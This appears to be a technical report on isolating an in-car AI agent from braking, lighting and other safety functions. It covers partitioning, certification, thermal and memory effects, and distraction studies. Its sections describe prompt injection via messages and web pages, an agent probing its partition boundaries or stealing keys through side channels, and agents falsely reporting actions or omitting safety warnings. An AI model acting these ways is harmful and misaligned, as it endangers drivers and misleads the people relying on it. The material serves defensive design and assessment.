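AgentGuardUtil's designers wanted the agent to complete more tasks, and some of their choices would be wrong in a safety barrier. A check that hits an internal error reports no problem, so that the error can't block a good action. After a limited number of revisions, the system releases the latest version even if a problem remains. A check that protects a safety function should refuse the request in both cases. Engineers should also review the translated rules and fix them before the car goes on sale, because a language model could mistranslate the policy.

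Refusing a request can also be unsafe. A driver who has lost the headlights, for example, needs them back at once. Requests that restore a protection should therefore have to meet fewer conditions than requests that remove one. The driver should also have a physical switch that works whatever the agent is doing.

### Why better training doesn't settle prompt injection

A language model receives the carmaker's instructions, the driver's words and the text of any message or web page in the same context. Syed and colleagues explain that prompt injection works because current models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

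The review cites a test of 30 agents with 1,054 cases. Attacks on one GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time, but GPT-4 is an old model, so that rate is weak evidence about today's agents. Developers can mark outside text with special symbols, use a second model to look for attacks, or train models to give trusted instructions more weight. Syed and colleagues conclude that such methods reduce the risk but don't solve the problem in general.

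Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that training and filters cannot rule out these attacks. A filter forces the attacker to deceive two models, which is harder but still possible. They compare prompt injection to the problem of images altered to fool computer vision, which researchers had not solved after more than a decade. They propose restricting the system around the model so that the system stays secure even when an attack on the model succeeds. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the restrictions must prevent that text from triggering a harmful action.

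In the simplest of their six designs, the agent only selects actions from a fixed list and never sees the results. It could raise the cabin temperature when someone says "I'm cold", and web pages couldn't influence it because it would never read them. But it also couldn't find a restaurant and summarize the reviews.

In a second design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads outside text. If the driver says, "Take me to the address in Anna's message", the agent plans to read the message, find the address and set the destination. Hidden instructions in the message can't add a call that raises the cruise speed, although they can still change the destination.

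In a third design, one model reads the message but can't call tools, and a second model calls tools without seeing the message. Ordinary software passes the address from the first model to the second as a value that the second can use but not read. The address may still be wrong, so this design also needs a check on it.

These designs make the agent less flexible, and a carmaker that advertises a general-purpose assistant may resist them. They are most attractive for the few calls that affect driving. For example, the car could disable those calls whenever the agent has read outside text in the current conversation. The final check on the safety side must not depend on this restriction, because the record of what the agent has read is in the agent's own partition, where an attacker could alter it.

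Asking the driver to confirm every command would be a poor substitute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A driver who has to confirm every temperature change will soon press the button without reading, even when the question is about cruise speed.

### The guard in CyberLLM

*CyberLLM*, from the Technical University of Munich, shows how a guard can use information about where a request came from. Its agents look for security flaws in vehicle software and propose repairs. Before each step of a repair, deterministic code asks four questions:

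- Is the agent's objective on the approved list?
- Does this kind of action fit that objective?
- Did everything that influenced the action come from an authenticated source?
- Does the action write only to trusted destinations?

A separate language model also checks whether the action serves the objective. It can block an action that the code accepted but can't approve one that the code refused, as in the formula above. If the guard refuses a step, the system plans again.

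The third question is the most relevant to prompt injection. The guard can refuse a request for a driving function if a web page has influenced it, even when the request looks reasonable. This works only if the system correctly labels each piece of text when it arrives.

The researchers measured how well the system finds flaws, but not how well the guard blocks harmful actions. They wrote nine ECU programs containing 47 flaws. Fixed rules found 16 of them (34 percent), and adding GPT-4o raised the total to about 33 (70 percent). Neither method raised a false alarm on two programs without flaws. The researchers also state that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but they report no experiment in which an attacker tried to get one past the guard. The design is sensible, but an assessor would still need that experiment.

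### What message protection can and can't do

After the messaging partition accepts a request, the request must still arrive intact. In Profile 1 of AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection, each message carries a 4-bit counter and an 8-bit checksum. The sender and receiver also share a 16-bit identifier, which they use to calculate the checksum but never send.

An 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, but there are 65,536 identifiers, so many identifiers can give the same checksum. A receiver could accept a message meant for another receiver. AUTOSAR notes that avoiding such overlaps limits a system to 255 independent identifiers. Profile 4, designed for longer messages, uses a 32-bit checksum and includes a 32-bit identifier in the message.

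Anyone who knows the formula and the identifier can calculate a valid checksum, so these measures protect against accidents but not deliberate forgery. To protect against forgery, the sender can add a message authentication code, which it calculates with a secret key. If the calculation includes a counter, an attacker can't simply record a valid message and resend it later.

| Protection | What it detects |
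|---|---|
| Counter | Lost, repeated or reordered messages |
| Time limit | Late or missing messages |
| Identifier | Messages from the wrong sender or for the wrong receiver |
| Checksum | Accidentally altered data |
| Authentication code | Messages from anyone without the key |

None of these would have kept the Z20's headlights on, because the request to turn them off came from a component with permission to send it. Syed and colleagues point out that cryptography can establish who sent a message between agents, but not whether the message is correct.

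Knowing the sender is still useful. If the agent's requests and the physical switches use different keys, the lighting controller can tell them apart. It can then respond to the switch at any speed and accept the agent's request only when the vehicle is in Park.

### Six requests in the illustrative car

The limits below are examples, and a carmaker would have to derive its own from a safety analysis.

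| Request | Can the agent send it? | Condition | Who makes the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the cabin temperature | Yes | 16 to 28 °C, at most one change every two seconds | Climate controller |
| Change the destination | Yes | A valid place on the map, and the driver starts the new route | Navigation software |
| Unlock the doors | Yes | Car stationary, and the driver presses a button | Door controller |
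| Switch off the headlights | Yes | Car in Park | Lighting controller |
| Raise the cruise speed | Yes | Cruise control on, value and rate within limits, and the driver presses a button | Driver-assistance function |
| Switch off lane keeping | No | The driver uses a physical switch | Driver-assistance function |

The benchmark by Afroze and colleagues also leaves lane assistance to the driver's own controls at highway speed. The agent can still help by explaining where the switch is, but it could mislead the driver in that conversation, and no check on commands would catch this.

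The table has no command for switching off emergency braking, because the messaging partition has no such call and the braking partition accepts nothing from the messaging partition. Leaving a command out gives stronger protection than refusing it, because a rule that refuses it could be written incorrectly.

City News Service reported in March 2026 that planned Chinese standards would also cover voice control of headlights, braking and steering. In a moving car, a voice command to switch one of these off would either not take effect automatically or require a second confirmation and a physical action, such as pressing a button. A separate draft would require physical controls for 19 driving functions from July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026).

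An assessor can test the table without a language model. A test program takes the agent's place and sends every listed call with values inside and outside its limits, in every vehicle state, with and without confirmation, and as fast as the channel allows. It also sends unlisted and malformed calls. The carmaker has to repeat the test only when the list, the rules or the code that enforces them changes.

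## Failures that partitioning does not prevent

Every boundary described so far depends on a hypervisor, a chip and a power supply that the agent and the braking function share, and any of these can fail. An agent can also endanger the driver without crossing a boundary, by distracting them or wrongly reporting that a safety function is on.

### Flaws in the separating software

BlackBerry's QNX division sells an operating system and a hypervisor for cars. BlackBerry says more than 255 million vehicles use QNX software, though not all of them use the hypervisor. In March 2026, QNX released Hypervisor 8.0 for Safety, which it designed to meet ASIL D, and said that faults in compromised software inside a virtual machine cannot affect the underlying operating system (QNX, 2026).

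That promise depends on the QNX kernel, and BlackBerry disclosed at least four kernel flaws in 2026. All four affected QNX OS for Safety, the edition meant for safety functions. *CVE-2026-4017* (2026) describes a buffer overflow like the one in the Nissan Leaf's CAN processor. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4018* (2026) describes a flaw in which the kernel checks something that can change before the kernel uses it. The messaging partition in the illustrative car avoids that mistake by copying each request before checking it. Either of these two kernel flaws could let an attacker read data, change data or crash the kernel. The flaw in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0515* (2026) is milder and gives the attacker no extra privileges.

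These three flaws require local access, meaning the attacker must already be running a program under QNX. An agent confined to a Linux virtual machine doesn't have that access, so an attacker would first need another flaw, perhaps in the software that imitates the virtual machine's devices. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4017* (2026) lists versions 7.0 and 7.1 of the QNX development platform as affected, but not 8.0. New designs can use 8.0, but cars already on the road may keep the older versions for years.

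A flaw outside the kernel usually does less damage. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-2474* (2025) describes an error in QNX software that reads image files. An attacker who exploits it controls only the program that opened the image, so the kernel can still protect everything else.

QNX flaws used to be rare in public records. The stack.watch page *Blackberry Qnx Software Development Platform* lists six from 2018 to 2023, with no more than two in any year. According to the site, its list can miss flaws filed under another product name. The four kernel flaws of 2026 may reflect harder searching or more disclosure by BlackBerry rather than worse code.

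The public entries give a rough idea of how long a flaw stays private. The first date in each row below is the day BlackBerry reserved an official number for the flaw, except in the last row, where it is the day researchers reported it. The first row comes from GCVE's *CVE-2025-8090* (2026) and the last from Zero Day Initiative's *BlackBerry QNX KEV File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

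| Flaw | Number reserved or flaw reported | Made public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, CVE-2025-8090 | 23 July 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 174 |
| Kernel, CVE-2026-4018 | 11 March 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 125 |
| File reader, outside the kernel | 31 March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 135 |

A repair takes longer than this to reach cars, because the carmaker still has to test it with its own software and deliver it. None of these entries records when any car received the repair. OffSeq lists no fixed version for CVE-2026-4017, and OpenCVE lists no solution for CVE-2026-0515, although BlackBerry may have given its customers a fix directly.

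A kernel crash is easy to notice because every partition stops at once and a hardware watchdog resets the chip. Changed data may go unnoticed until the braking function makes a wrong decision. A carmaker can reduce both risks by choosing a small kernel and removing features that only developers need. For example, only programs with permission to trace the kernel's activity can exploit CVE-2026-4018, and no program in a finished car should need that permission. A safety island that can stop the car without the hypervisor protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. It is needed even with seL4, because seL4's proofs depend on assumptions about other code.

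### Power, clocks and shared services

Partitions divide a chip's memory and processor time, but they usually share its power supply, clocks and reset circuit. If the supply voltage drops too far, calculations can go wrong in every partition, or the whole chip can restart. The agent may contribute to such a drop, because the accelerator's power draw rises sharply when the model starts generating text. Faults in the memory controller can also affect every partition. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, but it can't help if the controller stops working.

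Clock speeds can change without any fault. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (Kang, 2026) tested software on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX that picks the lowest GPU clock speed that meets a task's deadline. The software missed 25 to 28 percent of tight deadlines when it ignored the speed of the memory clock, and at most 1.3 percent when it took that speed into account. All partitions normally share one memory clock, so a timing test of the braking function is valid only for the memory speed used in the test. The carmaker should either lock that speed or test at the lowest one the chip may choose.

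Shared software, such as a trusted execution environment, can also be a common cause of failure. Hayton points out that GlobalPlatform, which publishes standards for these environments, sets rules for security isolation but none for isolation of performance or failures. An environment that meets the standard could therefore keep every key secret and still hang for all partitions at once.

Better partitioning does little against faults that come from a shared cause. The remedy is hardware that doesn't share that cause, such as a safety island with its own power and clock, or a second chip. Engineers look for shared causes in a dependent failure analysis, which is part of the certification argument.

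### Heat from the model

Heat is the common cause of failure most closely tied to an AI agent, because running its model through a long conversation produces a lot of it. When a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speeds to prevent damage. The processor cores and the accelerator usually share a cooling system, so the agent's model can heat the core that runs the braking function enough to slow it down.

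*ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports a test in which an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin ran an 8-billion-parameter language model for 150 minutes in a 48 °C chamber. The clocks ran at their normal speeds for the first 22 minutes. When the chip reached 98.6 °C, it cut the GPU's clock by 6.7 percent, and about a minute and a half later it cut the processor cores' clock by 3.5 percent. Further cuts followed, and the clocks recovered only after a restart. In a separate test that loaded only the GPU, the processor cores warmed by 0.86 degrees for each degree the GPU warmed.

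Lu and colleagues used a development board and timed the model's answers, not a safety task, but the effect on a safety task is easy to estimate. If a task's speed depends only on the processor clock, then:

running time = time at full speed / (1 − clock reduction)

In the earlier example with priorities, the braking task takes 4 ms and a more urgent wheel-speed task takes 1 ms every 5 ms. A slower clock makes both tasks take longer. The last row uses the largest cut in clock speed that Lu and colleagues mention for such chips.

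| Clock reduction | Braking task alone | Worst-case response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ms | 5 ms |
| 3.5% | 4.1 ms | 6.2 ms |
| 50% | 8 ms | 14 ms |

A 3.5 percent cut lengthens the response time by 24 percent, because the wheel-speed task runs a second time before the braking task finishes. The effect is worse under the fixed schedule with a window of exactly 4 ms, because the braking task would run out of time just before finishing and have to complete in the next window, more than 20 ms after it started.

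In a laboratory experiment reported in *MonTM*, Mettler, Rapp and colleagues (2023) ran a safety task and an ordinary task on neighbouring cores of a prototype processor. With conventional heat protection, the chip slowed both tasks, and the safety task missed its deadline when it had to do its longest calculation. A scheduler could not have prevented this because the two tasks shared no core.

Their remedy slows the ordinary tasks first. Each safety core sends a warning before it overheats, and the nearest ordinary tasks slow down. If the temperature keeps rising, the warning spreads to cores farther away, and at the highest warning level all ordinary tasks stop. In tests on an 80-core processor, the safety tasks met their deadlines, and ordinary tasks finished up to 45 percent sooner than with earlier methods. The design needs extra circuits, so a carmaker can't simply install it on an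 existing chip.

The guarantee also requires that the safety tasks alone never overheat the chip. Mettler and colleagues check this with a heat model, which in simplified form is:

spare temperature = chip's limit − hottest surroundings − warming caused by the safety tasks

Lu and colleagues cite temperatures of 61 to 80 °C for computers in the trunks of autonomous vehicles in direct sun. If the surroundings are at 80 °C and the chip's limit is 98 °C, the chip can get only 18 degrees hotter than its surroundings, compared with 50 degrees in their chamber test. If the safety tasks heat the chip by 10 degrees, the agent can add at most 8 more.

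Putting the agent's model on a separate, low-power accelerator avoids much of the problem. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times in a row on several devices at room temperature. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40 percent of its speed within three runs, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15 percent over all 20 runs. A Hailo-10H accelerator attached to a Raspberry Pi didn't slow down, and the two together used less than 2 watts. But the accelerator produced only 6.9 tokens a second, so a 40-token reply would take almost 6 seconds. The larger model in the illustrative car would be slower still.

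A power limit can also lower the clock speed before the chip gets hot. *Mosaic* (2026), a paper on a system for sharing server GPUs, reports that these slowdowns were fairly infrequent, but that how often they happened varied between GPU generations and computers. The system's method for predicting delays does not explicitly model them.

For a chip without special heat management, the carmaker can set the safety core to a speed that the chip can sustain in the hottest conditions, and calculate the braking function's running time at that speed. It can also slow the agent while the chip is still several degrees below the temperature that triggers its own protection. An assessor should ask for a timing test in a hot chamber with the agent running until temperatures stop rising, because a ten-minute test of Lu and colleagues' board would have shown no slowdown. These measures could still fail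 if a fan is blocked, so the car needs a way to stop safely if the chip shuts down.

### Hardware effects that cross partitions

Some hardware effects let software in one partition discover or change another partition's data even though every access obeys the access rules. A timing side channel reveals information through delays. For example, if two partitions share a cache, software in one can time its own memory accesses to detect which parts of the cache the other has used. Over many measurements, this can reveal a secret such as an encryption key.

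An agent could use a side channel to steal a key and do harm later, even though the side channel doesn't slow the braking function or change its data. In the illustrative car, the lighting controller uses different keys to tell the agent's requests from the driver's switches. If the agent learned the switches' key and could get a message onto the network, it could forge a command to turn off the headlights on the highway. Separating caches and storing keys in dedicated hardware reduce the risk, but partitions on one chip almost always share some hardware, and the seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels.

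Rowhammer is a memory disturbance that can change data directly. Main memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) explains that repeated access to some rows can flip bits through electrical interference, which breaks the isolation between programs. Page tables and the IOMMU can't detect this, because the agent uses only its own rows.

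Suppose the row next to the agent's memory holds the braking function's obstacle list, which records a car 2,000 centimetres ahead. Flipping the bit that stands for 4,096 would change the distance to 6,096 centimetres. The braking function would run on time and detect nothing wrong with the list, but it would act as if the car were 61 metres away instead of 20.

Researchers have extended these attacks to newer hardware. *DejaVu* (2026) cites work on DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, and on memory attached to GPUs. *HammerSim* (2026) cites GDDRHammer, a 2026 study of attacks that start on a modern GPU and cross to other components. This is worrying for a chip whose agent runs on a GPU, although GDDR is graphics-card memory and the Jetson boards described above use LPDDR instead.

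These are all laboratory results on general-purpose hardware. There appear to be no published tests on automotive chips, so it is unclear how easily an agent could cause the effect in a car. Manufacturers have added countermeasures to memory, and researchers are still examining and strengthening them, as the full title of *Chronus* (2025) indicates.

Even with current memory, a carmaker can leave unused rows between the agent's memory and the memory other functions use. It can also keep the obstacle list in on-chip memory that the agent doesn't share, or store a checksum with the list so that the braking function can detect changes. Error-correcting memory also helps, and its error counter can serve as a warning. Occasional random errors are normal, but a cluster of them next to the agent's memory deserves investigation.

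Flash storage has a similar weakness. The 2025 survey of memory security reports that repeated file operations can flip bits in neighbouring flash cells. If the agent and the braking function keep files on the same storage, the agent's file operations could damage the braking program. Checking the program's digital signature when the car starts would catch the damage, but the car would then need an intact spare copy.

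### A driver who is busy talking

A hypervisor cannot stop a conversation from distracting the driver. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They recruited 32 people, excluded six, and had the other 26 drive on public roads in Maryland while talking to Google's assistant Gemini Live. A small device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a button each time.

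| What the driver was doing | Vibrations missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 29% |
| Asking Gemini Live a single question | 45% |
| Having a longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% |
| Talking on a hands-free phone call | 43% |
| Checking sums while memorizing words | 52% |

Drivers also responded about a tenth of a second later during a longer conversation than when they only followed directions. At the route's highest speed limit, 45 miles an hour, a car travels two metres in that time. The drivers' glances away from the road averaged well under two seconds, and longer conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes.

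Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support using such assistants safely in cars. They point out that large studies of everyday driving have not linked hands-free calls to more crashes, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult. That argument is reasonable, but two of the five authors work for Google, the participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week, and the route avoided highways. A car's assistant is always available, so drivers may talk to it far more often than they make calls.

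*ChatGPT on the Road* reports a more favourable result. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people drive a simulator with no assistant, with one that played prepared sentences, and with one based on ChatGPT. Drivers kept a steadier speed and lane position with ChatGPT than in the other two conditions. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes, talking was optional, and a human operator triggered some of the assistant's lines. Steady driving and quick reactions are also different abilities, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

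Carmakers can limit distraction by having the agent stop talking when the driving software signals a difficult situation. The agent should be able to receive that signal but not suppress a warning sound from the braking function. Some distraction will remain as long as drivers can talk to the car.

### False statements about the car

Partitioning stops the agent in the illustrative car from switching off lane keeping, but not from telling the driver that lane keeping is on when it's off. The driver may then take their eyes off the road.

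*CAR-bench*, by Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), measures how often agents make up such answers. It gives an agent 58 tools for a simulated car and has a second language model play the driver. In 90 of its 240 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information that the agent needed. To pass, the agent had to admit that it couldn't do what the driver asked. The best models did so in all three attempts on only 60 percent of these tasks.

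The CAR-bench website's claim that the best model makes things up "40% of the time" overstates the problem, because the measure behind it counts a task as failed if the model gets any of three attempts wrong. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that answered correctly 84 percent of the time would score 60 percent, because 0.84³ is about 0.6. One false answer in six would still be far too many for questions about safety functions.

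The AgentGuardUtil system described earlier checks for this problem by comparing the agent's reply with the commands it sent. It rejects a reply such as "I have closed all windows" if the agent sent no command to close them. On the tasks with missing capabilities, Bouchekir and colleagues report success in 90 percent of single attempts and in all three attempts on 70 percent of tasks. There were only ten such tasks, so the improvement over CAR-bench's earlier results is uncertain.

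An agent can truthfully report that it sent a command even if the car didn't carry it out. *Automotive-ENV* (2025), a test of agents that operate a simulated cockpit, describes a case in which the agent judged from the screen that it had finished, without checking the vehicle's state. When a driver asks whether emergency braking is on, ordinary software should therefore answer with the status it reads from the braking function. The instrument cluster should show the same status in an area the agent can't draw over. The agent may still contradict that status in conversation, and drivers may believe the agent.

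An agent can also mislead by leaving out information. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to find questions that made car-manual assistants omit a relevant safety warning. For example, an assistant might explain how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather without mentioning that the weather can block its sensors. BMW's assistant omitted the warning in 15 to 45 percent of questions, depending on the test program, the manual and the language model.

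Most of the programs searched for questions likely to cause failures, so ordinary drivers would probably see fewer failures. But a simple baseline program that wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings still found omissions in 20 to 24 percent of cases. The language model that judged the answers also made mistakes.

Another test of a BMW assistant shows why such judges need checking. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the assistant answered a question about the car's "standby state" with information about its "idle state", and the automated judge accepted the answer. For questions about safety functions, a carmaker could have the assistant read out the manual's exact text, including the warning.

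### Whether a more capable agent changes the threat

A more capable agent is likely to expose an undiscovered flaw in the partition boundaries sooner. The boundaries still have to block the same things, because engineers already assume that the agent will do anything its partition permits.

In the CyberLLM experiment described earlier, adding a language model to fixed rules roughly doubled the number of flaws found in ECU programs. The researchers had written those programs as tests, so the flaws in a mature hypervisor would probably be harder to find. But GPT-4o, the model they used, is far from the strongest available in late 2026.

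Attackers and carmakers can both use such tools to find flaws. When a carmaker finds a flaw sooner, drivers benefit only if the repair also reaches their cars sooner.

The agent could also look for a flaw in the boundaries around it. An 8-billion-parameter model in a car may lack the skill to find one, but a larger model in the cloud with access to the car's tools might be able to. An assessor should therefore consider that the agent may deliberately look for a flaw even when no outsider has manipulated it.

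A carmaker can use AI tools to search its hypervisor, device drivers and messaging code for flaws before each release, and repeat the search when better tools appear. It also needs to be able to update the hypervisor quickly, not just the apps above it. While it tests a fix for a flaw, it can remotely switch off the agent in every affected car. The car loses a convenience but no safety function, provided engineers kept braking independent of the agent. Switching off the agent closes only one route to the flaw, so an attacker who enters through Bluetooth or the cellular modem could still exploit it until the fix arrives.

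## Building and judging the certification argument

After building these barriers, a carmaker has to convince an assessor that they work together. The assessor may come from another department or from an outside firm such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD or exida. For an ASIL D function, ISO 26262 requires the assessor to be independent of the team that built it and of whoever decides when to release it. The assessor judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

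Suppose the hazard analysis for the example car rates emergency braking ASIL D. The agent is QM, and the safety case has to justify putting both on one chip.

### The coexistence rule

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the criteria under which elements with different Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) may coexist. By default, everything on a shared computer must meet the highest ASIL of any element on it. An element may keep a lower ASIL only if the carmaker can show that no failure in it could spread to a higher-rated element and violate a safety requirement.

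The carmaker has to apply this rule to every element on the chip.

| Element | Could its failure violate a braking requirement? | Level it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's virtual machine | No, if the barriers around it hold | QM |
| Hypervisor | Yes, it enforces those barriers | ASIL D |
| Accelerator service | Yes, it sets memory permissions and traffic limits | ASIL D for that part |
| Obstacle recognition | Yes, braking relies on its list | ASIL D, unless an independent check backs it up |
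| Messaging partition | No, braking accepts nothing from it | Depends on the other functions it sends requests to |

Software that enforces a boundary must meet the ASIL of the function it protects. The carmaker therefore has to assess the hypervisor and part of the accelerator service to ASIL D, but not the language model.

### Dependent failures

The evidence for coexistence comes from a dependent failure analysis, which looks for connected failures. In a cascading failure, one element causes another to fail, for example when the agent's accelerator overwrites the obstacle list. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several elements, such as when the supply voltage drops.

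The agent can stay at QM if the carmaker rules out cascading failures from it. Common-cause failures matter when the argument relies on two elements not failing together, as it does for the main cores and the safety island.

Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* illustrates the analysis with a chip that forwards images from two cameras. The forward camera's channel feeds braking decisions and has an ASIL, while the reversing camera's channel is QM. Analysts check each part of the chip for ways a failure in the QM channel could cause a failure in the ASIL channel.

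The best remedy is to separate the channels on the silicon and give each its own clock, power supply and memory. Analog Devices calls this the most expensive option and says it is usually feasible only in a new chip. Otherwise, monitoring circuits can detect a failure in the QM channel and switch the channel off, or end-to-end protection can detect data damaged on its way to the receiver.

Monitoring inside the chip works only if the chip company developed the monitored circuits to an ASIL, because QM circuits lack the necessary diagnostics. The carmaker should therefore find out what level the chip company developed the AI accelerator to. If it was QM, the protection has to come from outside the accelerator, for example from a firewall in front of the memory. The diagnostics inside the chip are meant to detect broken hardware, so they would miss an agent that uses working hardware in a harmful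 way.

ISO 26262 also allows engineers to split a requirement between independent elements. Two elements developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement if no cascading failure or common cause can make both fail. This is useful for obstacle recognition because developing a neural network to ASIL D is very hard. A simple radar check on the safety island could be the second element.

In the illustrative car, however, the recognition partition owns both the cameras and the radar. The island would need its own connection to the radar before it and the partition could count as independent. Anything they still shared would have to meet ASIL D.

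| What the island and main cores might share | Evidence that they are independent |
|---|---|
| Power and clock | The island keeps running when a test cuts power to the main cores |
| Heat | The island meets its deadlines in a hot chamber while the agent runs |
| Sensor data | The island receives radar data without help from the main cores |
| Software | A list of common code, with a reason why an error in it cannot defeat both |
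| Updates | One faulty or forged update cannot replace the software on both |

### Approving a part before the car exists

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) examines why regulators approved whole aircraft and not their components, with Concorde's tyres as one example. In normal use, the tyres carry the aircraft's weight and transfer heat. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, a danger that nobody would find by studying the tyre alone. Similarly, an AI model can heat the processor core next to it, and a diagram of the software's interfaces would not show that connection.

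Rushby thought that software components on a shared computer could still be approved separately. The argument for each component includes explicit assumptions about the others, including how they behave after they fail. Partitioning makes this manageable because a failed component can then affect others only by supplying bad data or performing its own function incorrectly.

The safest approach is to assume nothing about how another component behaves, which allows even for malicious behaviour. This is possible for the braking function and the agent, because braking needs nothing from the agent. Braking does need obstacle recognition, but it could rely on a weaker guarantee, such as that each obstacle list is either correct or recognizably out of date.

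Rushby also wanted to prevent one failure from setting off a chain of worse ones. Suppose level 0 is normal service and level 1 is reduced service. If a fault in the recognition partition reduces it to level 1, braking may also drop to level 1 and warn the driver, but braking's drop must not then push recognition down to level 2. For the same reason, no component should control when another can proceed. The braking function should read the latest list and continue, because a reply from a failed component may never come.

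### What a certificate covers

Suppliers of hypervisors and operating systems also have to seek approval before they know which car will use their product. ISO 26262 allows them to develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes requirements and conditions of use, and an assessor checks the product against them. The supplier lists the conditions in a safety manual, and the carmaker has to show that its car meets them.

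TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* (2015) for QNX's operating system, which expired in 2020, allowed the product's use for safety goals up to ASIL D if the user followed the safety manual. It covered only the versions on a separate list, and only products identical to the one TÜV Rheinland had tested. A carmaker that changed the kernel would have lost that coverage.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Assumptions of Use* shows how an integrator can keep track of these conditions. S-CORE is an open-source project that develops common software for vehicles. The draft goes through the restrictions in the QNX safety manual, marks whether each applies, and gives a reason when one doesn't. It marks one of the first two as not applicable because the project has no target hardware. A carmaker that puts the software on a real chip can't use that reason and has to reconsider the restriction.

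A certificate also doesn't change who is responsible. QNX tells device makers that they must take "full ownership" of how a device behaves, even if they use someone else's components.

### The current certificates

| Product | Level | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| QNX OS for Safety 8.0 | ASIL D | Operating system |
| QNX Hypervisor for Safety 8.0 | ASIL D | Hypervisor and its supported virtual devices |
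| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0 | ASIL D | Configurations that use QNX |
| Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System | ASIL B | Linux operating system, as a safety element out of context |

A product's name can be misleading. According to QNX's *About This Guide*, the ordinary QNX Hypervisor is not safety-certified and must not be used in safety-related production systems. Related components can also have a lower safety rating. QNX's *Products & Updates* lists the separate QNX Filesystem for Safety 1.0 at ASIL B, so an ASIL D function that depends on it needs further evidence.

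QNX says its safety hypervisor can enter a "Design Safe State" to stop a guest operating system from bringing down safety-critical components. The integrator needs to know what still runs in that state. If entering it halts the whole chip, braking stops too, and the car then depends on the safety island.

QNX also lists ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity) certificates for its operating system and for itself as a supplier, but none for its hypervisor. An assessor can't assume that the hypervisor's ASIL D certificate covers security, though the lack of a listed cybersecurity certificate doesn't mean the hypervisor is insecure.

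NVIDIA's case is less clear because it has renamed DriveOS "Halos Core". NVIDIA describes Halos Core as certified and compliant with ASIL D, and ships it with software for running large language models. The TÜV SÜD certificate that NVIDIA identifies covers the QNX configurations of DriveOS 6.0. Thor's software began with DriveOS 7.0, so a carmaker using Thor should ask for the certificate for its exact release and check whether it covers the language-model software.

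The ASIL D certificate does not cover Linux either. In May 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed a Linux version for safety as a future product. NVIDIA's *Linux with Safety Extensions* now describes a production version that turns off debugging and console access. These changes are sensible but are not evidence that the version is certified.

In January 2025, exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) announced certification of the parts of Red Hat's operating system that support mixed-criticality software. Red Hat then obtained the ASIL B certificate for the complete operating system under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

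That edition is still in force. ISO marked Part 9 for revision in July 2024 but has not published a replacement. The 2018 edition exempts systems that were already under development when it appeared. If the next edition does the same, carmakers can finish current projects under the 2018 rules. But the 2015 certificate for QNX would have become invalid if the standards it was based on changed. Carmakers should check whether current certificates have the same condition.

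### Can Linux hold the boundary?

Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* (2025) presents Linux containers as an alternative to virtual machines for separating ASIL B safety functions from QM software. The kernel code that the ASIL B applications use is qualified to ASIL B, and Red Hat analyzes the rest of the kernel to show that it doesn't interfere.

Red Hat then tests for interference:

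- For memory, it sends unusual inputs to every kernel function that QM software can call, using a version of the kernel that detects memory errors.
- For time, it measures delays in the safety software while a test program on the QM side makes heavy use of the kernel.
- For other resources, it checks that whatever it has reserved for safety functions stays isolated under the same stress.

A separate hardware watchdog, rated ASIL B, provides a last safeguard. Red Hat also removes unnecessary kernel code and injects faults to test the kernel's protections.

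This is serious evidence for ASIL B, but it has limits. The memory tests can find errors but can't show that none remain. The timing tests measure delays but don't prove an upper limit on them. The watchdog can detect that the braking function has stopped, but not that someone has changed the recorded distance to the car ahead.

An AI agent also needs a driver for its accelerator. Red Hat certifies the drivers in the Linux source code, but requires its partners to certify any others to ASIL B or higher. Accelerator companies often supply their drivers separately. These drivers are large and could be expensive to certify, so the carmaker may prefer to put the agent and its driver in a separate virtual machine.

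The newsletter automotivecloudwatch argues that Linux should not enforce an ASIL D boundary. Its example is Januscape, a flaw disclosed in 2026 in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The flaw lets an attacker in a virtual machine corrupt the memory of the kernel that is supposed to contain that machine. Public exploit code can crash the whole computer, and the researcher who found the flaw reports that an attacker could also take control of it.

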